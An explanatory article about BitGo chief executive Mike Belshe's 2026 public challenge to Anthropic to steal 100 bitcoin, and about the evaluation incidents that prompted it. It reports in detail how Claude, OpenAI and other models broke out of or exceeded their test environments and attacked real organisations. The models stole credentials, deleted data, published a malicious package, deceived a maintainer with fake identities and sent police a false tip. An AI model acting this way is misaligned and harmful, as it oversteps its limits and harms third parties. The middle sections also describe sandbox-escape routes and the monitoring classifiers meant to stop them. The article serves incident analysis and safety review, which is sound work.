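# The BitGo chief executive's challenge to Anthropic to steal 100 bitcoin with Claude

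## What did BitGo's chief executive challenge Anthropic to do?

On 1 August 2026 Mike Belshe, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, posted on X the location of a BitGo wallet holding 100 bitcoin, worth about $6.3 million, and challenged the AI company Anthropic to take the coins. Two days earlier Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security tests that should have had no route to the internet. Belshe doubted that the break-ins showed real hacking skill.

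Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Thousands of computers keep copies of one public ledger, which assigns every coin to an address, a label anyone can look up. Spending the coins at an address requires a private key, a secret number that lets its holder authorise a transfer. In its coverage of the challenge, NDTV explained that control of these keys is what matters. BitGo sells custody, which means holding some or all of the keys on behalf of the owners of digital assets.

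Anthropic, an American AI developer, makes Claude, a family of AI models that write text and computer code and can operate other software when given the tools. Developers measure the hacking ability of such models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These exercises normally run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the program being tested away from real systems. In the three incidents, the sandbox was connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude attacked real organisations while working from instructions that described an isolated exercise.

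### The post

Cryptoast's *BitGo défie Anthropic* (2026), a French report that reproduces the post, uses the public ledger to date the coins' arrival at the address to Friday 31 July. In the post, on 1 August, Belshe wrote that Anthropic was either "terrible at building sandboxes... or excellent at marketing" "(or both)", and that he had had enough of its "hacking monster" games. He challenged the company to "Do it for real" and told it to "Go get it", referring to the bitcoin in the BitGo wallet.

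Belshe did not deny the break-ins. He suggested that whoever built the container was at fault, that Anthropic was presenting an embarrassment as proof of its product's power, or both. He does not address the possibility that the sandbox was bad and the models were also good at hacking, which is the combination a custody company would have most reason to worry about.

News reports added arguments to Belshe's short post. According to IBTimes UK's *Bitgo CEO Challenges Anthropic To Steal $6M in Bitcoin*, he held that moving funds out of a working custody system would be a more meaningful demonstration than incidents caused by testing errors. The report also notes that he never claimed BitGo's platform was impossible to compromise. Cryptometer's *BitGo CEO Stakes 100 BTC in Public Challenge* attributes a much broader claim to him, that advanced AI cannot overcome properly implemented cryptography,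 and presents the wager as a way to demonstrate this. Belshe may well believe that, but his post doesn't claim it, and someone could take the coins by stealing keys without breaking the cryptography.

Many headline writers also changed the addressee. Belshe tagged Anthropic's account, and the text that Cryptoast reproduces does not contain the word "Claude". Yet Cryptometer described the challenge in its headline as a test of "Claude's Hacking Abilities", and NDTV wrote that Belshe had challenged the Claude models to take the funds. The change is understandable, since readers know the name Claude and Anthropic's disclosure was about Claude's conduct, but it obscures who would have to act. People at Anthropic would have to direct the model at the wallet, equip it and answer for what it did. The literal wording didn't require them to use a model, so an Anthropic employee could also have met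 the challenge by persuading a key-holder to sign a transfer.

The prize was always 100 bitcoin, but the dollar figures in the coverage differ because reporters converted it at the price when they wrote and then rounded. Cryptoast used a price of $62,574 per coin, which gives $6.26 million, or $6.3 million rounded. The German outlet BTC-ECHO put the prize at $6.38 million, which implies a price near $63,800. IBTimes UK and Cryptometer wrote "roughly $6 million".

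### What Belshe left open

Belshe set no rules for the challenge, such as a deadline or a list of permitted methods. It was therefore unclear whether tricking a BitGo employee or attacking a supplier would count, or only a purely technical break-in. He also did not say whether a successful attacker could keep the money, and he offered Anthropic no legal terms.

Belshe's challenge has no start condition or end, but such contests can be better organised. The wallet maker Zengo once moved 10 bitcoin, then worth about $420,000, into one of its own wallets and invited the public to steal it. Zengo told participants which three recovery factors protected the wallet and even disclosed some of them. It ran the contest for 15 days and offered another $750 in bitcoin that people could win without breaking in. Zengo reported more than 200 attempts and no theft. That may not prove much about its security,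 but readers at least know how long the attackers had and what protections they faced.

He did not describe the wallet either. Most of the coverage presents it as one that needs two of three keys to approve a transfer. NDTV bases this on BitGo's standard design and cites no disclosure about this particular wallet. IBTimes UK mentions that BitGo also uses multi-party computation, in which several machines produce a signature together without any of them holding the whole key. It is also unclear whether the wallet is hot (its keys are used on online machines) or cold (its keys are kept and used offline), which would matter to an attacker more than almost anything else.

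It is also unclear who holds the keys. In BitGo's usual arrangement, as Cryptoast describes it, the customer has two keys and BitGo has one, so BitGo cannot move the funds alone. Here the customer may be BitGo itself or its chief executive. If so, BitGo and people close to it could hold all three keys. That could make the wallet easier to rob than a normal client's, because there would be fewer separate organisations to get into, or harder, because every key-holder would be a professional who knows the wallet is bait.

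None of the coverage names the owner of the coins. IBTimes UK reports that Belshe transferred them, and he wrote "I put this in" a BitGo wallet, but he could have used his own savings or the company's funds.

### Belshe and BitGo

Belshe is a software engineer by background. In an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023), in *Future of Finance*, he recalled joining Netscape, the company behind an early web browser, before it was famous, selling an email-search start-up to Microsoft, and then becoming one of the first ten people on Google's Chrome browser team. At Google he was also the lead author of HTTP/2, a major revision of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. In 2012 and 2013 he was working on early multi-signature wallets, which divide control of the same bitcoin among several keys.

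Belshe told Bitcoin News that he first thought bitcoin was probably a scam, then tried to hack it. His failure persuaded him that it "might actually be money that works". The challenge he put to Anthropic in 2026 resembles his own attempt more than a decade earlier. He seems to regard a failed theft as good evidence of security.

BitGo was founded in 2013. When CoinDesk (2023) named Belshe one of the year's most influential people in the industry, it described the company as one of the largest custody specialists in digital assets. BitGo had just raised $100 million at a valuation of $1.75 billion, in a year when investors were lowering their valuations of most cryptocurrency companies. It listed its shares in New York in January 2026. At the end of 2025, it looked after $81.6 billion in assets for 5,133 clients, according to the listing data that Cryptoast cites. In *BitGo CEO Mike Belshe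 Rejects Claim That AI Can Break Bitcoin*, Singh (2026) reports that, for the second quarter of 2026, clients rose from 4,621 to 5,833 and "normalized" assets rose from $49.6 billion to $65.2 billion. The normalized figures are adjusted, so comparing them with the $81.6 billion would not show whether the business had grown.

BitGo therefore has a direct commercial interest in showing that AI cannot empty its wallets. It is a publicly listed custodian whose business depends on keeping keys from thieves, and its clients have just read about AI models breaking into companies, so it has good reason to want a prominent counterexample. A hundred bitcoin was only about one part in 13,000 of the assets BitGo reported at the end of 2025, and nobody spends anything unless the coins are taken. The challenge brought BitGo news stories in English, French and German, several of which explained its multi-signature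 design at some length.

Cryptometer reports that cryptocurrency enthusiasts were divided. Supporters took the challenge as a show of confidence in institutional custody, while critics called it a marketing exercise for BitGo's platform. Both are probably right. Either confidence or a wish for publicity would have led a custodian to issue the challenge, though a confident one would have had less to fear. Supporters can fairly say that Belshe risked more than the coins, because a theft would have cost BitGo far more in lost clients than in lost bitcoin. Critics can reply that he was betting that Anthropic wouldn't try, which was much safer than betting on the wallet's security. There is some irony in his accusing another company of marketing through a stunt that advertises his own, though the accusation could still be true.

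### The June rumour

Belshe had already joined one public argument about Claude's hacking. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, recounted what General Joshua Rudd, who leads the military's Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), had told him about Mythos, a Claude model that Anthropic restricts to vetted partners. Rudd had said that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours, a line The Economist quoted. On 21 June the betting-market company Polymarket posted on X, as breaking news, that the NSA "confirms" the feat. Proto Thema's *Το Mythos της Anthropic φέρεται να «έσπασε» απόρρητα συστήματα* reproduces the post, which many people took to mean that an AI had hacked the agency.

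The NSA had made no such statement. The general was describing an authorised exercise by a red team, meaning people or models allowed to attack a system to find its weaknesses. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Belshe called the "NSA confirms" version false. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, conceded that he should have added caveats. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes him as saying that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions".

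Cryptoast overstates this episode by calling it an earlier clash between Belshe and Anthropic. The claim Belshe rebutted came from a senator via social media, not from Anthropic, and he corrected only the label. Without the false confirmation, there is still a general's second-hand account of a Claude model getting into defended government networks during an authorised test. The account is weak evidence because nobody has published the details, but it concerns a harder target than a misconfigured sandbox, and the two alternatives Belshe offered in August did not allow for it.

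### From August to December

Anthropic had not responded to the challenge by early August, according to IBTimes UK and Cryptoast, and no later coverage up to early December reports a reply. The company had just apologised for three unauthorised break-ins, so one would expect it to stay silent whether or not it thought Claude could succeed.

IBTimes UK checked the ledger on Sunday 2 August and found no outgoing transactions from the address. That is the latest check with a precise date, though NDTV described the coins as untouched around 4 August. Anyone with the address can repeat the check in a few seconds, so a theft would very likely have been noticed, and no outlet has reported one. This is decent evidence that nobody has stolen the 100 bitcoin, but weaker evidence that they are still at the address, because Belshe never promised to leave them there and their owner could have moved them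 to another wallet at any time.

If the coins had stayed, their value would have swung widely. Bitcoin traded at around $79,500 on 28 August, when Belshe discussed the market and pending legislation on CNBC, according to Asianet Newsable's *BitGo CEO Says Bitcoin Is A ‘Barometer Of Excitement’ For Crypto*. At that price, the prize would have been worth almost $8 million. On 3 December, bitcoin fell below $51,000 before recovering to about $52,600, according to IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Dives Below $51,000 After NSA Encryption Warning*. At the recovered price, the coins would have been worth some $5.3 million, about a sixth less than on the day of the post.

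Belshe moved on to other subjects fairly quickly. The published outline of his 20 August interview, The Block's *Bitgo's Belshe on Bitcoin and the Clarity Act* (2026), includes a closing segment on AI, encryption and civil liberties but does not list the challenge. In October he rejected the idea that AI would break Bitcoin's cryptography, and Singh's report of those remarks mentions the August challenge. He has not added the missing rules or declared a winner in any of this coverage.

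His company also signed an open letter, rather different in tone from the post, asking the leading AI developers to give Bitcoin's defenders access to their strongest models. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, published the letter on 10 August, nine days after the post. Unhashed Newsletter's *Bitcoin defenders want what hackers have* lists BitGo among more than three dozen firms backing it, along with Coinbase, Block, Blockstream and ARK Invest. Bitcoin Magazine later put the number of signatories at more than 70 organisations.

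The signatories complain that AI companies often exclude the volunteers who maintain much of the software Bitcoin depends on from programmes that give security specialists access to the most capable models. They say the public versions of those models refuse a good deal of legitimate security work, which pushes researchers towards weaker models that anyone can download. Attackers can turn to alternatives such as stolen access and purpose-built hacking tools. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos, had grown to roughly 200 organisations by late May. The launch partners that IBTimes UK names include a bank, chip makers and security firms, but no cryptocurrency company.

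According to Unhashed Newsletter, the signatories want early access to the models with the strongest security skills, enough computing power to use them, and secure environments for examining private code. They also want small and independent maintainers to qualify, and a direct line to the AI companies' security teams. Only vetted people would get access. The newsletter also describes a case that supports the request, in which attackers had drained merchants' funds through a critical flaw in BTCPay Server, software that merchants use to accept bitcoin. A volunteer group that reviews code with AI helped find the flaw. The same group has reported thousands of possible flaws across hundreds of Bitcoin-related projects, though people still have to check which are real.

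The letter BitGo signed and Belshe's post seem at odds. The letter makes sense only if frontier models are very good at finding holes in software that people's money depends on, while the post invites readers to suspect that talk of such abilities is advertising. The two positions could be consistent, since AI might endanger a merchant's payment server without threatening two keys in a professional custodian's wallet, but Belshe drew no such distinction on 1 August. BitGo's signature suggests that the company takes the models more seriously than his joke implied.

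The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. Its entry on the challenge, *BitGo CEO Challenges Anthropic's Claude AI to Hack 100 Bitcoin Wallet*, classifies the event as an "AI Incident". The page labels both the summary and the justification as AI-generated, and a disclaimer warns against reporting the contents as the views of the OECD or its members. The justification conflates the July break-ins, which did happen, with the "potential theft" of coins that the same entry describes as untouched. The monitor also has a category for hazards, meaning events that could lead to harm but have not yet done so. Even that category would overstate the danger of a post on X that no AI system is known to have acted on. Including this entry in a count of AI incidents would exaggerate how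 often AI does damage.

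## What had Claude done to prompt the challenge?

Anthropic disclosed the incidents on Thursday 30 July 2026. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, each a single attempt by a Claude model at one security exercise. In six runs, the model reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to others. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

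Anthropic began its review on 23 July because its rival OpenAI had announced on 21 July that models it was testing had escaped and attacked another firm. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, which bears on whether it could have accepted the challenge. By the next day it had found all three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so nobody at Anthropic had noticed it for about three months. The share of runs involved, six out of 141,006, is a poor guide to how often Claude would attack a real system given the chance, because most such exercises offer no route to one.

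All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular, an AI security start-up, had built for Anthropic. The exercises were accidentally connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag, so a model that got stuck on its practice target had good reason to look elsewhere. The models still had their safety training, but Anthropic ran them without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to block misuse of released models, because it wanted to measure what they could do without those safeguards.

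Anthropic revised this account in September, after a longer investigation, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The revision adds a fourth incident, which brings the total to seven runs, and gives several unflattering details about the first three incidents. Belshe had only the July version when he wrote his post.

### The break-ins

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user in a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the practice target for most of the session without success. It then came across a real company with a nearly identical name, whose application was on the public internet, and attacked that application instead. This happened in all four runs of the exercise. The model extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm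 in its July report.

In the run that Anthropic later examined most closely, Opus 4.7 also downloaded every user's email address, pulled chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped only when the company's system stopped responding. It had written in its reasoning that the website was real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with changes to see what would have restrained the model. With a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which it acted against the company fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading. With an explicit prohibition from the operator, the share fell to zero.

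Claude Mythos 5, from the restricted Mythos line, took a less direct route. It found a document instructing the fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. Mythos 5 decided to publish a package under that name, with malicious code hidden inside, and wait for its target to install it.

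To do this, Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency, at one point writing that it did not control a wallet's key. This is the closest Claude came in any of the incidents to the kind of theft Belshe proposed, and a thief trying to take his 100 bitcoin would also lack the private key. The failure is weak evidence that Claude couldn't take them, though, because Mythos 5 needed only enough money for a phone number, looked briefly, and then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

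The package was online for less than an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors, who install new packages on purpose to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. The break-in was less impressive than it sounds, because such scanners exist to run strangers' code. The vendor's mistake was to leave working credentials where that code could reach them.

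Mythos 5 stopped only when its session ran out of time, while it was preparing another malicious package. Early on, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions.

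The third model was an unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it. It tested whether the internet it could see was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. It scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application by well-known methods, such as reading credentials from an exposed debugging page. It downloaded files and planted a script for controlling the machine remotely. Then it recognised the name of a real company, declared the target out of bounds and stopped.

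In July Anthropic emphasized this ending. The newest of the three models had behaved best, which fitted the idea that more advanced models respond more appropriately, although the company warned against drawing strong conclusions from three cases. The September replays make the ending look more like luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment of recognition and let it take up to ten more actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of attempts.

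The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally knocked out its own practice target, which made the task impossible, so it tried to give up. The command for giving up failed because of another configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Between those attempts, it found a stranger's machine, took a password from a file there, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. Anthropic missed this case in its July search and found it only while collecting transcripts for an outside reviewer. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

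An ordinary customer could not easily have repeated any of this. Anthropic tested transcripts of the first three incidents on the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, the generally available counterpart to Mythos 5, and found that they would have blocked all three. Only Anthropic, or one of the few partners with access to a model without such safeguards, could therefore have used Claude's full capabilities against the BitGo wallet.

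### Were the sandboxes to blame?

Belshe's jibe about terrible sandboxes was harsh, but it didn't go much beyond what Anthropic had already admitted. In July the company wrote that it and Irregular could have checked every connection before the tests began, watched the logs as the tests ran, and read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. Irregular had built the faulty environment, which Belshe's post didn't mention, but Anthropic promised to fix the problems as though they were its own responsibility.

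Anthropic admitted more a month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). It said it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Careless containment was evidently not limited to one supplier, because Anthropic had also found various misconfigurations in its own internal sandboxes that models had used. None of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

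By then Anthropic had paused its evaluations, changed how it ran them and started again. It built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers who work with models without safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access and that the exercise is solvable, since models tend to stray when the intended target doesn't work. It also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions. The models in these tests were told "You do not have internet access," which was false, whereas "You should not access the internet" would have applied whether or not they had access.

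More incidents became public on 9 October. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude models had submitted real forms on live websites and used access tokens to reach public data that normally costs money. One model exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The department's system marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Some of the sites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Ghaffary reported, also on 9 October, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions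 on US govt websites* that the Trump administration was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents.

Belshe was right about containment, and events in the autumn strengthened his case. But weak containment explains only how Claude got out, not why the models attacked what they found there. Anthropic's first explanation for the attacks put too little blame on the models. In July it described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the model through a test. Forkast objected early on that the models' conduct suggested a more complicated explanation, and in September Anthropic adopted much the same view. It wrote that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. It also named two faults in the models themselves. They habitually interpreted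 evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

### Was it marketing?

The July report describes less skilled hacking than the phrase "hacking monster" suggests. Anthropic wrote that Claude had used "basic techniques" such as exploiting weak passwords, that it had found no complex vulnerabilities, and that it had reached the internet through a path somebody had left open. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusion. Anthropic later found that Claude had never tried to hide its tracks, so the organisations probably weren't watching closely.

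Some news coverage made the incidents sound more dramatic than Anthropic's report did. Fortune and the American broadcaster PBS ran nearly identical versions of an Associated Press story by the same reporter, both including the phrase "basic techniques". PBS used a plain headline, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). Fortune's headline, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), contradicts Anthropic's statement that Claude did not deliberately try to escape. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) describes Opus 4.7 as "chaining together multiple vulnerabilities", though Anthropic had written only that the model found and exploited some. By contrast, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explained near the top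 that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online.

Journalists supplied most of the drama about the three break-ins, though someone who had seen only the headlines could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was showing off. Belshe was not alone in wondering about this. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, ran a piece on the break-ins headed "Real worry or marketing?". Anthropic may well have benefited from headlines it didn't write, but that is different from being "excellent at marketing".

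The parts of the July report that read like promotion promote Anthropic's good conduct. The report closed with a list of differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's, nearly all of them flattering to Anthropic. It said that the company had found the problem through its own review, that its models had used access that was already open whereas OpenAI's had broken out, and that its latest model had stopped on realising that the target was real. Belshe could have criticised that list with some success. In its September findings, Anthropic withdrew much of it, including the reassuring account of why the models attacked and the significance of the research model's stop. A company mainly interested in its image had little reason to publish those corrections. Dismissing them as promotion too would mean treating every company's admission of fault as advertising.

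A better reason for doubt is that nearly everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic. It has published a transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check that case to some extent. For the rest, it turned to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. By 9 September the two had signed an agreement for an investigation lasting an initial eight weeks. METR would have access to transcripts and to employees, whom Anthropic would allow to share confidential information. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as staff, for safety reviews. METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early December.

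### The cases outside Belshe's post

Belshe did not mention the OpenAI case, which was eleven days old when he posted and fits his two explanations much less well. OpenAI (2026) had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, also with safeguards reduced, on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The models had no direct internet connection and could only fetch software packages through an intermediary program inside OpenAI's network. They found a flaw in that program that its maker did not know about and used it to reach the internet. They then targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold the test answers.

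According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models began exploiting the flaw on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live infrastructure between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, after Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intruder. The models combined credentials that people had carelessly exposed online with previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. Anthropic reported nothing comparable in its own three cases. On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, Simon Willison, an independent software developer who follows these incidents closely, called Anthropic's incidents similar to OpenAI's, "albeit less impressive", in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Willison, 2026).

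OpenAI's models had to find the hole in their sandbox before they could get out, and that takes the skill Belshe was questioning, though the sandbox could also be called terrible. Belshe was addressing Anthropic, not OpenAI, and his post works reasonably well as a complaint about one company's press coverage. But as an argument that AI models can't really hack, it left out the best recent evidence that they can.

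The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on 4 August, three days after his post and too late for him to consider. Its technical paper, quoted in Willison's (2026) *Incident Report*, dates the activity to 25 to 28 July. The institute had run its exercises 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions and attributed 17 to Mythos 5. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* names GPT-5.6 Sol as the other model involved.

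*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that, in the worst case, the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and the institute found no resulting harm.

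The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, as Anthropic pointed out in its August post, so the incident didn't result from a leak in the sandbox. The models went beyond what the testers had sanctioned. Their attacks failed, so the incident is better evidence of what Mythos 5 will try than of what it can do. A custodian still has more reason to study this failure than the successful break-ins through weak passwords. Where people have to approve a bitcoin transfer, an attacker may do better to deceive one of them than to look for a flaw in the software, and Mythos 5 tried that kind of deception without anyone asking it to.

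## What protects bitcoin in a BitGo wallet?

Moving coins out of a standard BitGo wallet requires signatures from two of its three private keys. A thief could try to compute the keys from public information, which would require breaking Bitcoin's cryptography, or could get two signatures by theft or deceit. Thieves have mostly not tried to break the cryptography. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday*, a common method is to hack into a company's computers and steal its keys.

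### How a transfer is authorised

BitGo's *Wallets Overview* calls the three keys the user key, the backup key and the BitGo key. Each private key has a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them. A multi-signature address on the Bitcoin ledger is normally a hash of a rule that lists the three public keys and requires valid signatures for any two of them. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and nobody can feasibly work out the original data from it.

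A transfer starts as a draft stating which coins to spend and where to send them. Normally the holder of the user key signs the draft and passes it to BitGo. One signature doesn't satisfy the rule, so a thief who intercepted the draft at this point couldn't use it to move the coins. BitGo checks the draft against the wallet's policies and, if it complies, signs it with the BitGo key and broadcasts it. Computers across the network then check that the rule matches the address, that two of the listed keys made the signatures, and that the signatures cover this exact transfer. They would reject it if someone had changed the destination after signing. But they can't check who used the keys, or whether those people understood what they were signing.

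The policies are meant to cover some of that gap. Clients can cap how much leaves in a given period, restrict who may start or approve a transfer, and list the only addresses that may receive funds. According to BitGo's *Self-custody hot wallets*, BitGo countersigns only transfers that meet every policy. For businesses, BitGo's *Custody Starter Architecture Overview* recommends keeping most of the money in a custody wallet that can pay only into the client's own intermediate wallet, with approval from several administrators. A thief who got a withdrawal through those controls would only have moved the coins to another of the victim's wallets. The same guide recommends few or no policies on the small wallet that handles daily payments.

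Only BitGo enforces these policies. The network accepts valid signatures from any two of the three keys. Transactions usually use the user key and the BitGo key. The user and backup keys can also move the coins without BitGo, which is useful if BitGo goes out of business, but a thief with those two keys would not be subject to BitGo's spending limits.

BitGo can also require two signers through multi-party computation, in which two parties with shares of a key jointly compute one ordinary signature. The network cannot check how many parties made the signature, so the two-of-three requirement depends on the signing software and not on a rule in the ledger. BitGo considers the two methods equally secure.

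BitGo chooses between multi-signature and multi-party computation depending on the currency's blockchain. Bitcoin supports multi-signature wallets directly, so Belshe's wallet is probably one of those. But BitGo also offers a pooled trading account that relies on a single key, and a single-signature wallet for Lightning, a network for fast bitcoin payments. Belshe's phrase "a BitGo wallet" could cover either, though he would be unlikely to choose one of them to demonstrate BitGo's security.

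### Who holds the keys

Cryptoast described two keys for the client and one for BitGo, which is correct for self-custody, where the client runs the wallet and BitGo countersigns. But in full custody, which BitGo describes as its most secure service, BitGo creates and holds all three keys.

| BitGo wallet | User key | Backup key | BitGo key | How the signing works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-custody, hot | Client | Client | BitGo | Client signs on an online machine |
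| Self-custody, cold | Client | Client | BitGo | Client signs on an offline machine |
| Full custody, always cold | BitGo | BitGo | BitGo | BitGo's staff make both signatures |

Mitch Kochman, BitGo's director of platform sales, also says that in full custody BitGo holds all three keys offline, in different places. BitGo therefore has the keys to spend a custody client's coins at any time, and its internal rules, not the Bitcoin network, prevent it from doing so. BitGo spreads the key material across several bank-grade vaults, encrypts each key with a separate password, and lets no one person control more than one key to a given wallet.

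A custody client can request a withdrawal but does not sign it. A BitGo operator checks the client's identity over video, and BitGo then signs with the user key. A different operator downloads the transfer into BitGo's offline signing program and signs with the BitGo key, and BitGo broadcasts the signed transfer. BitGo promises to complete the process within 24 hours. Clients can set policies that waive the video call under conditions they choose, but this also removes an obstacle to theft.

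In self-custody, protection depends largely on whether the wallet is hot or cold. The owner of a cold wallet creates the keys on a machine that has never been connected to a network, and sends BitGo only the public keys. To spend, the owner downloads a draft transaction, signs it on the offline machine and uploads the signed version. An attacker on the internet cannot reach the private keys directly, but could tamper with the draft before it gets to the offline machine and hope that nobody checks it closely.

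A hot wallet is more convenient than a cold wallet but easier to rob. According to BitGo's *Create Multisignature Keys*, the client creates the keys on an online machine, encrypts them with a passphrase and sends BitGo the encrypted copies. BitGo recommends using the client's BitGo login passphrase, so a thief who learned it would have the means to unlock the user key and part of what is needed to log in. The client can also upload an encrypted backup key, and if it were encrypted with the same passphrase, that passphrase would unlock both keys. Clients can avoid this by storing and using their keys on their own server.

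How an attacker could get the 100 bitcoin depends on which of these wallets Belshe used. If it is a hot self-custody wallet, the obvious targets are the passphrase and the computer on which Belshe or a colleague signs. If it is a full custody wallet, breaking into that computer might only let the attacker request a withdrawal. The attacker would still have to fool an operator on a video call and get past a second operator, or corrupt BitGo's own signing process. If it is a cold self-custody wallet, the attacker would have to deceive whoever uses the offline machine or physically steal the keys. Skill at breaking into servers would therefore give a model a decent start on the hot wallet but help it little with the others.

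### Guessing a key, and stealing two

Bitcoin's signatures rely on an elliptic curve called secp256k1. A curve of this kind is a set of points together with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. A private key is a whole number k, chosen from roughly 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. The public key K is the point that results from adding a fixed starting point G to itself k times:

K = kG

A computer can get from k to K in a fraction of a second, because it can reach large multiples of G by repeated doubling. Nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to go back from K to k. Finding k from K is called the discrete logarithm problem, and an attacker who solved it could sign as the owner.

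Trying private keys one at a time would take about 2²⁵⁵ attempts on average. The best general attack that anyone has published, Pollard's rho method, is far quicker. It moves through points on the curve until two different routes arrive at the same point, and from that coincidence the attacker can calculate k. Such a collision tends to appear after about the square root of the total number of points, which means about 2¹²⁸ steps. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, faster than any existing supercomputer could manage, the sum is:

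2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ steps

3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds ≈ 10¹³ years

That is several hundred times the age of the universe to break one key. An attacker needs two keys but can break them one after the other, so requiring a second signature only doubles the time. Two-of-three signing is meant to protect against stolen keys and adds almost no protection against a mathematical attack.

How much it helps depends on whether the keys are really separate. Suppose that over some period a thief has a probability p = 0.01 of stealing any particular key, and that success with one key makes success with the others no more likely. These figures are purely illustrative. The thief could steal exactly two keys in three different ways, or could steal all three:

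Exactly two: 3p²(1 − p) = 0.000297

All three: p³ = 0.000001

Two or more: 3p² − 2p³ = 0.000298

The risk of theft falls from 1 in 100 with a single key to about 1 in 3,400. The arrangement also lets an owner who loses one key spend the bitcoin with the other two.

Now add a probability of 0.001, again invented, that one failure yields two signatures at once. A flaw in software that both signers use might do it. So might a false request that persuades the first signer and then passes every later check. The total becomes:

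0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000298) ≈ 0.0013

The shared failure now accounts for more than three-quarters of the risk. Halving the chance of stealing each key would reduce the total by only about a sixth, while halving the chance of a shared failure would reduce it by nearly two-fifths. Separate thefts would be the larger danger if the chance of stealing each key were above about 1.8%. That chance should be well below 1.8% for a professional custodian that keeps its keys in vaults, so the custodian should gain more from looking for whatever its signers have in common than from buying a better vault.

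In full custody, the signers work for the same company, use its software and follow its procedures. Kochman proposes dividing the keys among separate institutions, and cites Onramp Bitcoin, an asset manager that launched such a service with BitGo, Kingdom Trust and Coincover. He writes that this eliminates exposure to any single counterparty. It would help if one institution failed or turned dishonest, but less so if two institutions relied on the same faulty program or were told the same convincing lie.

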